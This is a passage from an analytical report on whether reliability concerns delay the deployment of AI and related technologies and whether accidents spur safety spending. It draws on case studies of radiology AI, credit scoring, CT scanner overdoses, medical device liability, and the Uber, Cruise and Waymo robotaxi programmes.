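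The managers then tried the tools on their own patients' scans, and none met expectations. "The segmentation is atrocious!" one of them said of the brain tumour tool, which had included half the scalp. To find out why, the managers examined the "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and score a program. For many of the tools, these were only the opinions of other radiologists, who often disagree with one another. The experts who labelled the mammograms had not looked at the patients' earlier images, an omission that would be malpractice in the clinic. A high AUC showed that a program agreed with those experts under artificial conditions, and the managers came to doubt the value of such agreement.

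The hospital nevertheless moved ahead with three of the five. The managers wanted the brain tumour tool because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was "horrible", and the bone-age tool because that field had no settled standard either. They could accept mistakes from the chest X-ray tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the scans. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear because their errors could do more harm. The ultrasound tool also slowed each diagnosis because the doctor had to draw boxes around every lesion.

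This evidence comes from one hospital, where moving ahead with a tool meant exploring it further, not using it routinely. But the managers had no fixed standard of reliability. They considered how serious a mistake would be and how good the alternative was. Disappointing accuracy counted against all five tools but decided the outcome for at most two.

### Credit

Credit scoring is different because lenders have let statistical formulas make or guide decisions for decades. In a traditional scorecard, each fact about an applicant adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. A machine-learned model can combine the same facts in thousands of ways and may predict repayment better. Lenders who keep the scorecard already trust an automated method, so their choice doesn't show a distrust of machines. For them to switch, the new model has to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing the scorecard.

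Four demands on such a model tend to get lumped together as reliability:

- *Accuracy* means that the model separates the applicants who will repay from those who won't.
- *Stability* means that it goes on doing so when the economy or the mix of applicants changes.
- *Explanation* means that the lender can say why the model turned someone down, as American law requires.
- *Fairness* means that it does not refuse people on grounds the law forbids, or on others that closely track them.

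Accuracy is much easier to check in lending than in driving. A lender with a million old loans, 3% of them unpaid, has 30,000 failures to test a model on before using it to make loans, though the records don't show whether applicants the lender refused would have repaid. Stability is harder to check, because a model trained on loans from good years has no data from a recession, and a lender may wait years to learn which of its new loans are bad.

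Requirements for explainability and fairness can block a model that is accurate and stable. A bank supervisor who objects to an opaque model because nobody can check it well enough is making a reliability demand, even if the supervisor has no complaint about how often the model fails.

Cost alone can also prevent deployment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model would save a small lender $200,000 a year in bad loans, but that testing, documenting and maintaining it would cost $300,000 a year. The lender will keep its scorecard even if it believes every claim made for the model.

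### How much of the delay reliability explains

Reliability explains most of the delay in deploying self-driving cars up to the point where companies could remove the human operator. If everyone had accepted the cars of 2019 as safe, companies could have eliminated the operator, their largest running cost, and expanded years earlier. We can be fairly confident of this because the main rival causes, operating losses and mapping, were largely results of unreliability. Cost and vehicle supply probably explain more of the remaining delay than reliability does, though that is less certain while regulators can still order cars off the road.

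In radiology, distrust is probably the main reason programs do not read scans alone, since almost no users in 2020 would have allowed it. But it likely accounts for less than half of the slow spread of programs that assist radiologists. Even if every hospital had trusted those programs completely, most would still have had to find the money and fit the software into their routines, and many would have saved little time. In premise 2, *q*, the chance that safety work would end the delay, was therefore low for a developer whose customers were mainly waiting for someone to pay. Confidence in these conclusions is moderate, because the surveys mix different respondents and some who complained about cost may have been worried about errors.

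In credit, the delay probably had little to do with doubts about accuracy and much more to do with the demand for explanations. This is the least certain of the three verdicts because it rests on how lending works, not on a count of lenders. A survey asking lenders whether they use machine learning would not settle the question, since a bank may use it to detect fraud but keep a scorecard for loans. Better evidence would come from lenders that built a machine-learned model, found that it predicted repayment better than their scorecard, and decided not to use it.

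## When fear of accidents raises spending on safety research

When fear of accidents hurts a product's sales, its developer may spend more on making it safer or may give up on it. Economists have studied this choice most closely in medicine, where patents and regulatory filings show what each firm worked on. The best evidence for premise 2, that a delay makes safety work worth paying for, comes from computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body.

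### The scanner overdoses of 2009

On 8 October 2009 the FDA warned American hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had caused the error a year earlier by changing a scanner's settings to see blood flow better. A week after the warning, the New York Times began a series of more than 20 articles on medical radiation. The first article also described a small boy who had spent 68 minutes in a scanner for a procedure that normally takes a few minutes.

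In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used the scandal as a natural experiment to test whether it led firms to develop risk-mitigating technologies, their term for innovations that lower the probability or severity of an accident. The scanners were no more dangerous than before, but people had become more afraid of them. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that a CT scan raises the lifetime risk of cancer, and in a 2010 survey, 25% did. The FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules, and there was no recall. Congress held a hearing but never passed the bill discussed there.

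The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much a group changed after an event with how much a similar but less affected group changed over the same period. The second group's change is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the event. The treated group was eight patent subclasses on radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control. The control group was the 132 subclasses that cover other features of the same kinds of machine. The data covered patents from 2005 to 2015.

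After the scandal, patenting in each safety subclass rose by 1.78 patents a year relative to the controls. Galasso and Luo estimate that each subclass would otherwise have had about 1.63, so safety patenting rose by about 110%.

This figure may be too high, because the same 37 organisations held most of the patents in both groups. A company that moved engineers from image quality to radiation safety would raise one count and lower the other, so comparing the two would exaggerate the gain. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the comparison with more distant technologies, such as ultrasound machines and medical implants, and found an increase of between 56% and 87%. The increase was still 36% in their strictest test, which left out every organisation that patented in both groups.

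The increase also took time. The gap between the groups widened after 2010 but became statistically significant only in 2013. The newspaper series had ended by then, so the work seems to have continued after at least the worst of the publicity.

Many patented ideas never reach a patient, but manufacturers also filed about 30% more applications to sell radiation-emitting diagnostic devices than expected from the comparison. Most of the increase came from applications that mentioned "dose".

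The behaviour of doctors and hospitals helps to explain why. After 2010 the number of high-radiation procedures for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of imaging. Over the same period, hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Fear of radiation explains both changes. A loss of interest in CT would have led hospitals and clinics to buy fewer scanners, while lower scanner prices might explain the upgrades but not the fall in scans. Both changes were larger in California and Alabama, home to the six hospitals that the FDA investigated.

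The study has no figures for research spending and did not measure how many cancers the new scanners prevented. But it comes close to showing that some safety work would not otherwise have happened, which is rare because most accounts of a company's response to an accident have no control group.

### Easy fixes and a method from the 1970s

Some of the new technology was simple. Manufacturers added displays that showed the dose, alarms that went off when the dose passed a threshold, and software that recorded it in a standard form. These features would have helped prevent the error at Cedars-Sinai, whose chief executive had asked for several of them. Regulators deserve some of the credit, since the FDA recommended the features and the manufacturers' trade association wrote them into its standards.

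The other innovation changed how a scanner turns X-ray data into a picture. For 30 years nearly all scanners had used filtered back projection, which is fast but needs a lot of radiation to produce a sharp image. The alternative, iterative reconstruction, starts with a guess at what the inside of the body looks like and improves it step by step. It can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s, but it used to take about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. Even on modern computers it was slower, and its pictures looked so artificially smooth that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them.

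An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that before 2009, doctors mainly wanted a new scanner to let them "see more stuff". Afterwards they were willing to accept a worse picture for less radiation. Among applications to sell CT systems after 2010, 38 of the 66 that offered iterative reconstruction mentioned a reduced dose, and none of the 118 without it did. One radiology chief called the lower dose "a real selling point". Neither the FDA nor the trade association had asked for iterative reconstruction, so regulation can't easily explain why manufacturers invested in it.

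The law may still have had an indirect effect, because hospitals that feared radiation also feared malpractice suits. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, an essay by the same two economists, describes their earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability. Doctors who expect to pay for their mistakes want equipment that helps prevent them.

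GE and Siemens, the two largest manufacturers, were offering iterative reconstruction by 2010, too soon after the scandal to have developed it from nothing. The scandal gave them a reason to sell and improve a method that already existed. The version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* published in *Management Science* found that firms of all sizes increased their patenting to a similar degree, but that large incumbents did more to introduce new products and adopt the more radical technology. In terms of premise 2, the chance *q* that safety work would satisfy customers was high because a remedy already existed, and the largest firms had the most sales to gain from it.

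### When more fear means less innovation

Galasso and Luo argue that fear of accidents shifts research towards safer products, but that total research tends to grow only if existing products are much less safe than science could make them. If products are already close to that limit, research may shrink, because firms abandon risky projects and have few safer ones to replace them with.

Their model makes the condition precise. Give each scanner a quality *v* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1, and let *F* be the cost that a hospital expects from radiation. The hospital values a scanner at *v* − *rF*, and it prefers a new scanner to its old one if the new one has the higher value. Suppose that inventors are equally likely to think of any combination of quality and risk. If the old scanner has quality *v*₀ and risk *r*₀, the share of possible new scanners that the hospital would prefer is

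1 − *v*₀ + *F*(*r*₀ − ½)

A rise in *F* therefore increases the share of ideas worth developing if the old scanner's risk is above ½, and reduces it if the risk is below ½. Suppose an old scanner has a quality of 0.5 and a risk of 0.8. If *F* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share goes up from 62% to 68%. If the risk is only 0.2, the same rise in fear cuts the share from 38% to 32%.

The exact threshold of ½ depends on the assumption that all combinations are equally likely, which nobody could check for a real industry. More generally, research on products safer than the old one increases in both cases, even when total research falls. That might satisfy someone who cares only about safety work, but it depends on inventors being able to think of safer products and develop them. CT manufacturers could do this, but it is much less certain that frontier labs can.

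### Suppliers who left the market

Firms can also respond to the risk of accidents by refusing to do business. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had begun to break up inside patients. Since Vitek could no longer pay, patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of its material.

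DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mostly for fear of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to patenting of other medical devices, even when they excluded the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the litigation. They found no fall in polymer patenting, since polymer makers had plenty of other customers.

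In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, but the researchers present this only as an illustration and did not estimate the law's effect precisely.

This is consistent with the scanner study. A scanner manufacturer could make its own product safer and charge for the improvement, whereas DuPont did not design jaw implants, could do little to improve them, and had almost nothing to lose by leaving. The profit that safety work might have saved, *D* in premise 2, was a few thousand dollars, so hardly any safety work could have been worth its cost. Increasing a firm's liability leads it to do safety work only if it can reduce the risk and earns enough from the product to justify the expense.

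Lawsuits against a product's own manufacturer have had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 large medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind at issue. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, patenting did not slow, and the devices the firm introduced during and after the litigation were safer than its earlier ones.

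One possible reason for the delay is that lawyers often advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the patients' lawyers may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The threat of liability can lead a firm to invent a safer device but wait several years to sell it.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what large American manufacturers in many industries paid for product liability insurance in the early 1980s with what they spent on research and development. At low and moderate liability costs, firms that faced higher costs did more research. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%. At very high costs, the effect turned negative. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, which Brookings takes as a sign that firms were redesigning their products to be safer.

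The data show only which firms had high insurance costs and high research spending at the same time. Research may partly be raising insurance costs, because inventive firms sell unfamiliar products and insurers may charge them more. Still, the reversal at high costs fits DuPont's experience and suggests that a severe enough threat of liability will reduce research even in firms that would do more of it under moderate pressure.

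### Conflicting results on recalls

Studies of recalls and safety warnings disagree about who responds. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, examined American medical device recalls between 2003 and 2015. A firm that recalled a device took longer to bring out new devices of the same kind, while its competitors sped up. In 2005, for example, Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators after patients died. It did not submit another new model to the FDA for six years, while its rivals Medtronic and St. Jude Medical submitted new models in rapid succession. A later version of the research, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, put the delay at up to 43 days for each recall, enough to cost a firm more than $10 million in revenue.

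The drug industry showed the reverse pattern. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) found that after the FDA issued a safety warning about a firm's drug, the firm's research spending as a share of assets rose by 21% relative to firms without a warning. Other companies still developing drugs for the same diseases became more likely to end those projects.

A product failure affects competitors differently in the device and drug industries. A faulty defibrillator is an opportunity for any rival whose model works. A warning about a drug may make doctors wary of every new treatment for the same disease, and the firms with the best reason to stay in that market are those that have already paid for sales staff and built relationships with doctors. A device recall also diverts the firm's engineers to repairs. The scanner manufacturers avoided that disruption, which may be one reason GE,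 whose machines were involved in the overdoses, increased its safety patenting along with its competitors.

Neither study shows much about whether fear of accidents raises spending on safety research. Drug companies spent most of the extra money on buying drugs that other companies had already begun to test, and Krieger and colleagues found no significant increase in new projects within the affected firms. A replacement drug may well be safer than the old one, but the 21% rise in research spending can't be read as an equal rise in safety work. The device study counts all new products, whether or not they are safer.

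### A model of AI companies and their customers

Frontier labs often sell other companies access to their models, and those companies build products with them and deal with the public themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculated how much safety work this arrangement would produce if everyone maximised profit. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the model's provider loses nothing directly.

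Using the model gives each agency a cost per unit of sales of

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

*a* is what the cost would be if the model had nothing left to learn from safety training, and *n* is the effective amount of safety data used to train it. *b* sets how expensive the model's remaining mistakes are, and β sets how quickly more data removes them. (This *b* is unrelated to the *b* used earlier for customers' estimate of harm.) *n* combines the provider's data, which helps every agency, with data that an agency collects for itself.

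Suppose *b* is 0.2 and β is 0.5. With 100 data points, the accident term, *b*/*n*^β, is 0.2/10, or 0.02. Halving it to 0.01 takes 300 more data points, and halving it again to 0.005 takes another 1,200, so at some point the next improvement costs more than it saves.

Where that point lies depends on who pays. In the example with ten agencies, suppose each loses $100,000 in profit for every 0.01 added to its costs, and a data point costs $1,000. An agency acting alone would stop at 100 data points, because going on to 400 would cost it $300,000 and save it only $100,000. If the provider collected the extra data, the ten agencies would save $1 million between them, so the work would be worth its $300,000 cost.

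But the provider may not do it, because it has to spend the money before it negotiates its fees. Each agency then bargains separately and keeps part of the benefit. If the provider can recover only a quarter of the savings through higher fees, it gains $250,000 from work that cost $300,000. Leaving aside the effect of competition on prices, the provider would do best to stop at about 184 data points, although it and the agencies together would gain from continuing to about 464. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but the bargaining doesn't lead them to do so.

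Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest in its own safety data, because a more reliable chatbot attracts customers from the others. Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits. But competition also lowers their profits, which makes any improvement less valuable, so stronger competition can reduce the total amount of safety work. A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in the model, though a very strict one could cause the provider to leave the market or the agencies to stop using AI.

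The model partly supports premise 2. A provider can profit from safety work even if accidents cost it nothing directly, because customers will pay more for a safer AI system. But the model also gives a reason to expect that the company best placed to do this work will do too little of it.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A catastrophe might not follow that pattern, since developers would have few or no examples to train on. The price a travel agency will pay for a safer chatbot also does not reflect any harm to people who are not the agency's customers.

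## Self-driving firms after their cars were stopped

Self-driving firms mostly avoid the problem in Tsoy's model, where a provider has to share the benefit of its safety work with its customers. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each wrote the driving software and ran the cars, so they bore the losses from a crash directly and kept most of the commercial gain from preventing one. These three should therefore be among the AI companies most likely to do safety work when a deployment stalls.

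### Uber after the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped all its road testing the next day, and a week later the state's governor suspended its permission to test there.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and each time the label changed it did not use her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although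 Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators had encountered pedestrians doing so.

The software recognised that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that would still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, and the car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking hard as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit her at around 20 mph.

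Uber had also removed two protections. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. The operator that night, whom prosecutors later charged, was streaming a television show on her phone.

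When Uber went back on the road in December 2018, it had made these changes:

- The software braked immediately in an emergency, even if it could only soften the crash.
- It remembered an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross mid-block.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radar to another frequency.
- Each car carried two trained people, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
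- A new safety department, independent of the engineers developing the car, took over operator training and operational safety.
- Testing was limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version detected the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have prevented the crash. The simulation is weak evidence about other crashes, because engineers who know the test crash in advance can build software that passes. But the faults they corrected were general. A system that discards an object's past path whenever it reclassifies the object will also make mistakes about cyclists and wheelchair users.

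Most of this was safety work by this report's definition, and Uber gave up a great deal of speed and territory for it. A few cars on a one-mile loop cannot drive enough miles to show whether the measured risk fell.

Much of the work was probably also additional. NTSB attributes the technical changes partly to the system's "continued development", so better path prediction might have arrived anyway. But Uber probably wouldn't otherwise have brought back the second operator, whom it had only recently removed, or supervised operators more closely. Uber had cameras on the operators before the crash, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

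This is a problem for premise 2. Several of the fixes were cheap, and Uber already knew how to make them. It had a strong reason to act early, given the damage a fatal crash would do to its plans, but it acted only after someone had died. A firm that underestimates the chance of an accident will also undervalue safety work.

Uber seems to have increased both the share of its research spending that went to safety and the amount. Its prospectus for its 2019 stock market listing put research spending on ATG, its self-driving unit, and other experimental projects, such as flying taxis, at $457 million in 2018, up from $384 million the year before. This total grew even though the cars spent nine months of the year off public roads, so if safety's share of it rose, the amount did too. Uber and its investors paid for ATG's work, as the unit was earning nothing from passengers. In 2019, Toyota, its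 supplier Denso and SoftBank's investment fund agreed to put $1 billion into ATG.

The work had little time to mature. In May 2019 ATG told the NTSB that it would need four to five years to introduce a full safety management system, the kind of company-wide process that airlines use to find and control risks. ATG released the 2020 version of its safety case framework, but in December 2020 Uber transferred ATG to Aurora, a competitor, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Aurora published its own safety case framework in 2021, so the approach ATG had paid for may have continued after the deal.

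### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's early accounts to officials left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Changing Lanes' *The Cruise Shutdown Is Bad News for Tesla* describes the consequences of what Cruise later called "submitting a false report". The company paused its commercial service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it cancelled a vehicle it had been designing specially for driverless rides.

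Cruise did some safety work in response. It recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It also paid outside lawyers and engineers to investigate, published their findings, and hired its first chief safety officer. When its cars returned to the road in other cities in 2024, they had human drivers.

Cruise did this while shrinking. In December 2023 it laid off about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and GM planned to cut its spending on Cruise by about $1 billion in 2024.

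Safety almost certainly took a larger share of Cruise's remaining budget, because most of the people who lost their jobs worked in commercial operations and corporate roles. It is much harder to tell whether the amount spent on safety rose. GM reported an adjusted operating loss of about $2.7 billion at Cruise in 2023, which is close to what Cruise spent, since it had very little revenue. A cut of $1 billion would leave 63% of that budget, so safety spending would have risen only if its share grew by more than 59%, such as from 10% to over 16%. An increase that large is possible for a company that had just hired a safety chief and put drivers back in its cars, but nobody outside Cruise can confirm it because the company did not publish safety's share of its spending.

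The increase in safety work, whatever its size, was brief. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and two months later Cruise dismissed about half of its remaining staff. Its chief safety officer also left. GM took over the technology for use in the driver-assistance systems of its ordinary cars, where some of the engineering may still be useful.

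Cruise's regulators were reacting to both the car's behaviour and the company's account of it, and nobody knows whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the crash alone. Cruise had not been forthcoming with the regulator about what was on the video, though disclosing it was the least expensive part of safety work.

### Waymo's money and its crash record

Waymo had no single disaster like the other two, and it has had much more money for longer. Alphabet paid for everything until 2020, when Waymo raised $2.25 billion, partly from outside investors. The business newsletter Stratechery expected this funding to produce "a needed shift in incentives". Waymo raised another $5.6 billion in 2024, before its recent $5 billion loan. Alphabet's accounts combine Waymo with several other ventures and give no figure for safety spending, so we have to judge the company by what it has produced.

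Waymo has produced much more public evidence than its competitors. Its staff have published a description of its safety case, papers on how to compare driverless cars with people, and a study that simulated fatal crashes of human-driven cars in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

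The most important publication is the online crash record, which Waymo updates regularly. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below follow from the rates and percentages it gives:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
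| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo's crash figures in this comparison come from reports that federal regulators require, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been too high or too low.

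Another adjustment helps Waymo. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the company raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it rests on only three crashes. The true expected number could plausibly be as high as nine, but even that would be about 85% below the human figure, so chance can't explain much of the gap.

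Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has persistently criticized such comparisons. On the day California suspended Cruise, he told San Francisco's transport authority that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles of driving, and that companies had driven about 5 million each in the city (Koopman 2023, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*). He added that press releases overstated the companies' own studies. Waymo has since driven more than 100 million miles, so the objection that it has driven too little is now weak for injuries.

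Kalra and Paddock's calculation still applies to deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast episode, puts the shortfall at about a billion miles.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars made little difference in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver should expect a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

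Koopman (2024) also argues that a car with good overall numbers is still unsafe if it drives negligently or puts extra risk on one group of people. The pedestrian figures are reassuring about risk to one group, but there is evidence of negligent driving by Waymo's cars. In November 2026 federal regulators began to examine why the cars kept passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed a software update meant to prevent them.

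### The 2026 freeway ban

Waymo's worst regulatory trouble came on freeways, which its crash comparison leaves out. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into closed construction zones. It filed a recall in June and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

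Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained people at the wheel.

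Later that month Waymo filed two recalls. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One followed a collision and concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic told them to. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, before it filed the notice. The other concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes, which happened eleven times between 1 October and 9 November. At the end of November Waymo had no fix for this, so it kept its cars off freeways.

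None of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared even in a crash record that included freeways. Yet a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people at once. The DMV and Waymo's statisticians can both be right, because the DMV was judging what could happen while the statisticians were counting harm that had already occurred. This matters for premise 4, since an excellent average is weak evidence about the danger of a rare failure that, by luck, has not yet hurt anyone.

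The nationwide pause counts as safety work by the tests set out earlier because it removes the hazard, outsiders can verify it, and Waymo gives up fares for it. The repair after the first pause was less successful. Waymo resumed deployment, and the cars made the same mistake again within months. The DMV caught the failure because it was still monitoring Waymo after the first recall.

Market pressure probably was not the main reason for Waymo's pause. Waymo went further than California's order required, but it was about to file a federal recall, and regulators elsewhere could have followed California's example. There is no sign that riders had stopped asking for freeway trips.

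### Whether safety made Waymo successful

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla. They observe that Waymo has the strongest reputation for safety and the most commercial success, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and failed. They add that Tesla has often been accused of using its customers as testers, and that the consequences of its attitude to safety are not yet known. They think safety caused these outcomes. As evidence, they say that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that safety was also a factor in Uber's failure.

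There is good evidence that the suspension slowed Cruise's deployment. Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco until then, and it never ran a driverless commercial service again. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing, which left Waymo as the only company licensed to deploy in the state.

It is less clear whether the crash led Uber to give up ATG. Uber did so 33 months after the death, during a pandemic that had destroyed much of its taxi business and after years of heavy losses. It might well have sold an expensive research group in 2020 even if nobody had died in Tempe. The crash kept ATG's cars off the road for most of a year and did a good deal of damage to its reputation, which probably made the decision to sell easier.

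With only four companies, the safest would also be the most successful a quarter of the time by chance. People also tend to judge a company's safety culture after they know about its crashes, and one crash can depend heavily on luck. Cruise's crash, for example, began when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of its car.

Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. It had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in October 2022 because its owners stopped funding it. Safety evidently did not guarantee success, and Waymo's success has at least three other explanations.

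Waymo's success may be due to a rich and patient parent, Alphabet. GM and Uber also spent heavily, so money alone was not enough, but neither could absorb losses for as long as Alphabet, which earns enormous profits from advertising. Changing Lanes argues that traditional carmakers are poorly equipped for the robotaxi business, which would explain the failures of both Cruise and Argo. Alphabet's patience may also explain Waymo's caution, since a company that doesn't need revenue next year can keep safety drivers in its cars for longer. Semafor attributes Waymo's slow rollout to Google's understanding of the risk. If Alphabet's wealth produced both Waymo's safety and its success, the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

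Waymo also started early, as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded and six before Uber set up ATG. This gave it more time to collect data and to make its mistakes at low speed with someone at the wheel. The extra time would help with both safety and sales, so, like the parent's money, it makes it hard to tell whether one led to the other.

After Cruise left, Waymo was the only company offering driverless rides in San Francisco, so its market share there is weak evidence of what riders thought of its safety. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) warns that a single dominant firm could abuse its position. Riders who think such a firm is unsafe can go back to human drivers, but they can't switch to a safer robotaxi, so more of the pressure for safety has to come from regulators.

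The evidence supports a narrower claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's. A serious safety failure can destroy a self-driving company, as it very probably did Cruise, but a company with a good safety record survives only if someone keeps funding it. Market forces also mattered less than the phrase "market success" implies, because the DMV stopped Cruise and passengers had little to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account allows for this. They describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, with the threat of losing a licence always in the background, and they say that races to cut corners on safety end once regulators make companies bear the costs. But under Nardo's three theses, their best example belongs with regulation.

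### What investors can see

Investors paid for the safety work at all three companies, and passengers' fares covered little or none of it. The demand for reliability therefore affected this funding through investors' expectations of future profit, and depended on what investors could observe.

Koopman has argued that owners who plan to sell a company or list it on the stock market have reason to favour what they can demonstrate over safety, because they need to impress buyers within a few years. Buyers can see a car handle a difficult junction in a demonstration, but not that its rate of fatal crashes has fallen from one per ten million miles to one per hundred million. The founders may have left before anyone finds out. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who founded the driverless truck company Starsky Robotics, gave a similar account when it closed in 2020. Starsky had spent much of its effort on safety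 engineering, and investors had no way to tell that work from a competitor's promises.

Uber before the crash fits this argument fairly well. It was preparing for a stock market listing, it cut its crews so that it could run more cars, and it accepted weaker emergency braking to avoid the jerky ride that false alarms cause. But Uber did its most serious safety work after the crash, when the listing was still ahead. The death had been widely reported, so investors could see the safety problem clearly, and fixing it became part of making the company attractive to them.

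Waymo fits the pattern less well. It has had outside investors since 2020, and over the following years it published more safety data than anyone else in the industry. One possible reason is that the data made safety visible to investors, who can't inspect the braking software but can read that serious crashes are down by 95%. But a company has most reason to improve what it publishes, and until regulators took an interest, there was no comparable public count of how often Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

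## Radiology AI and who paid for the evidence

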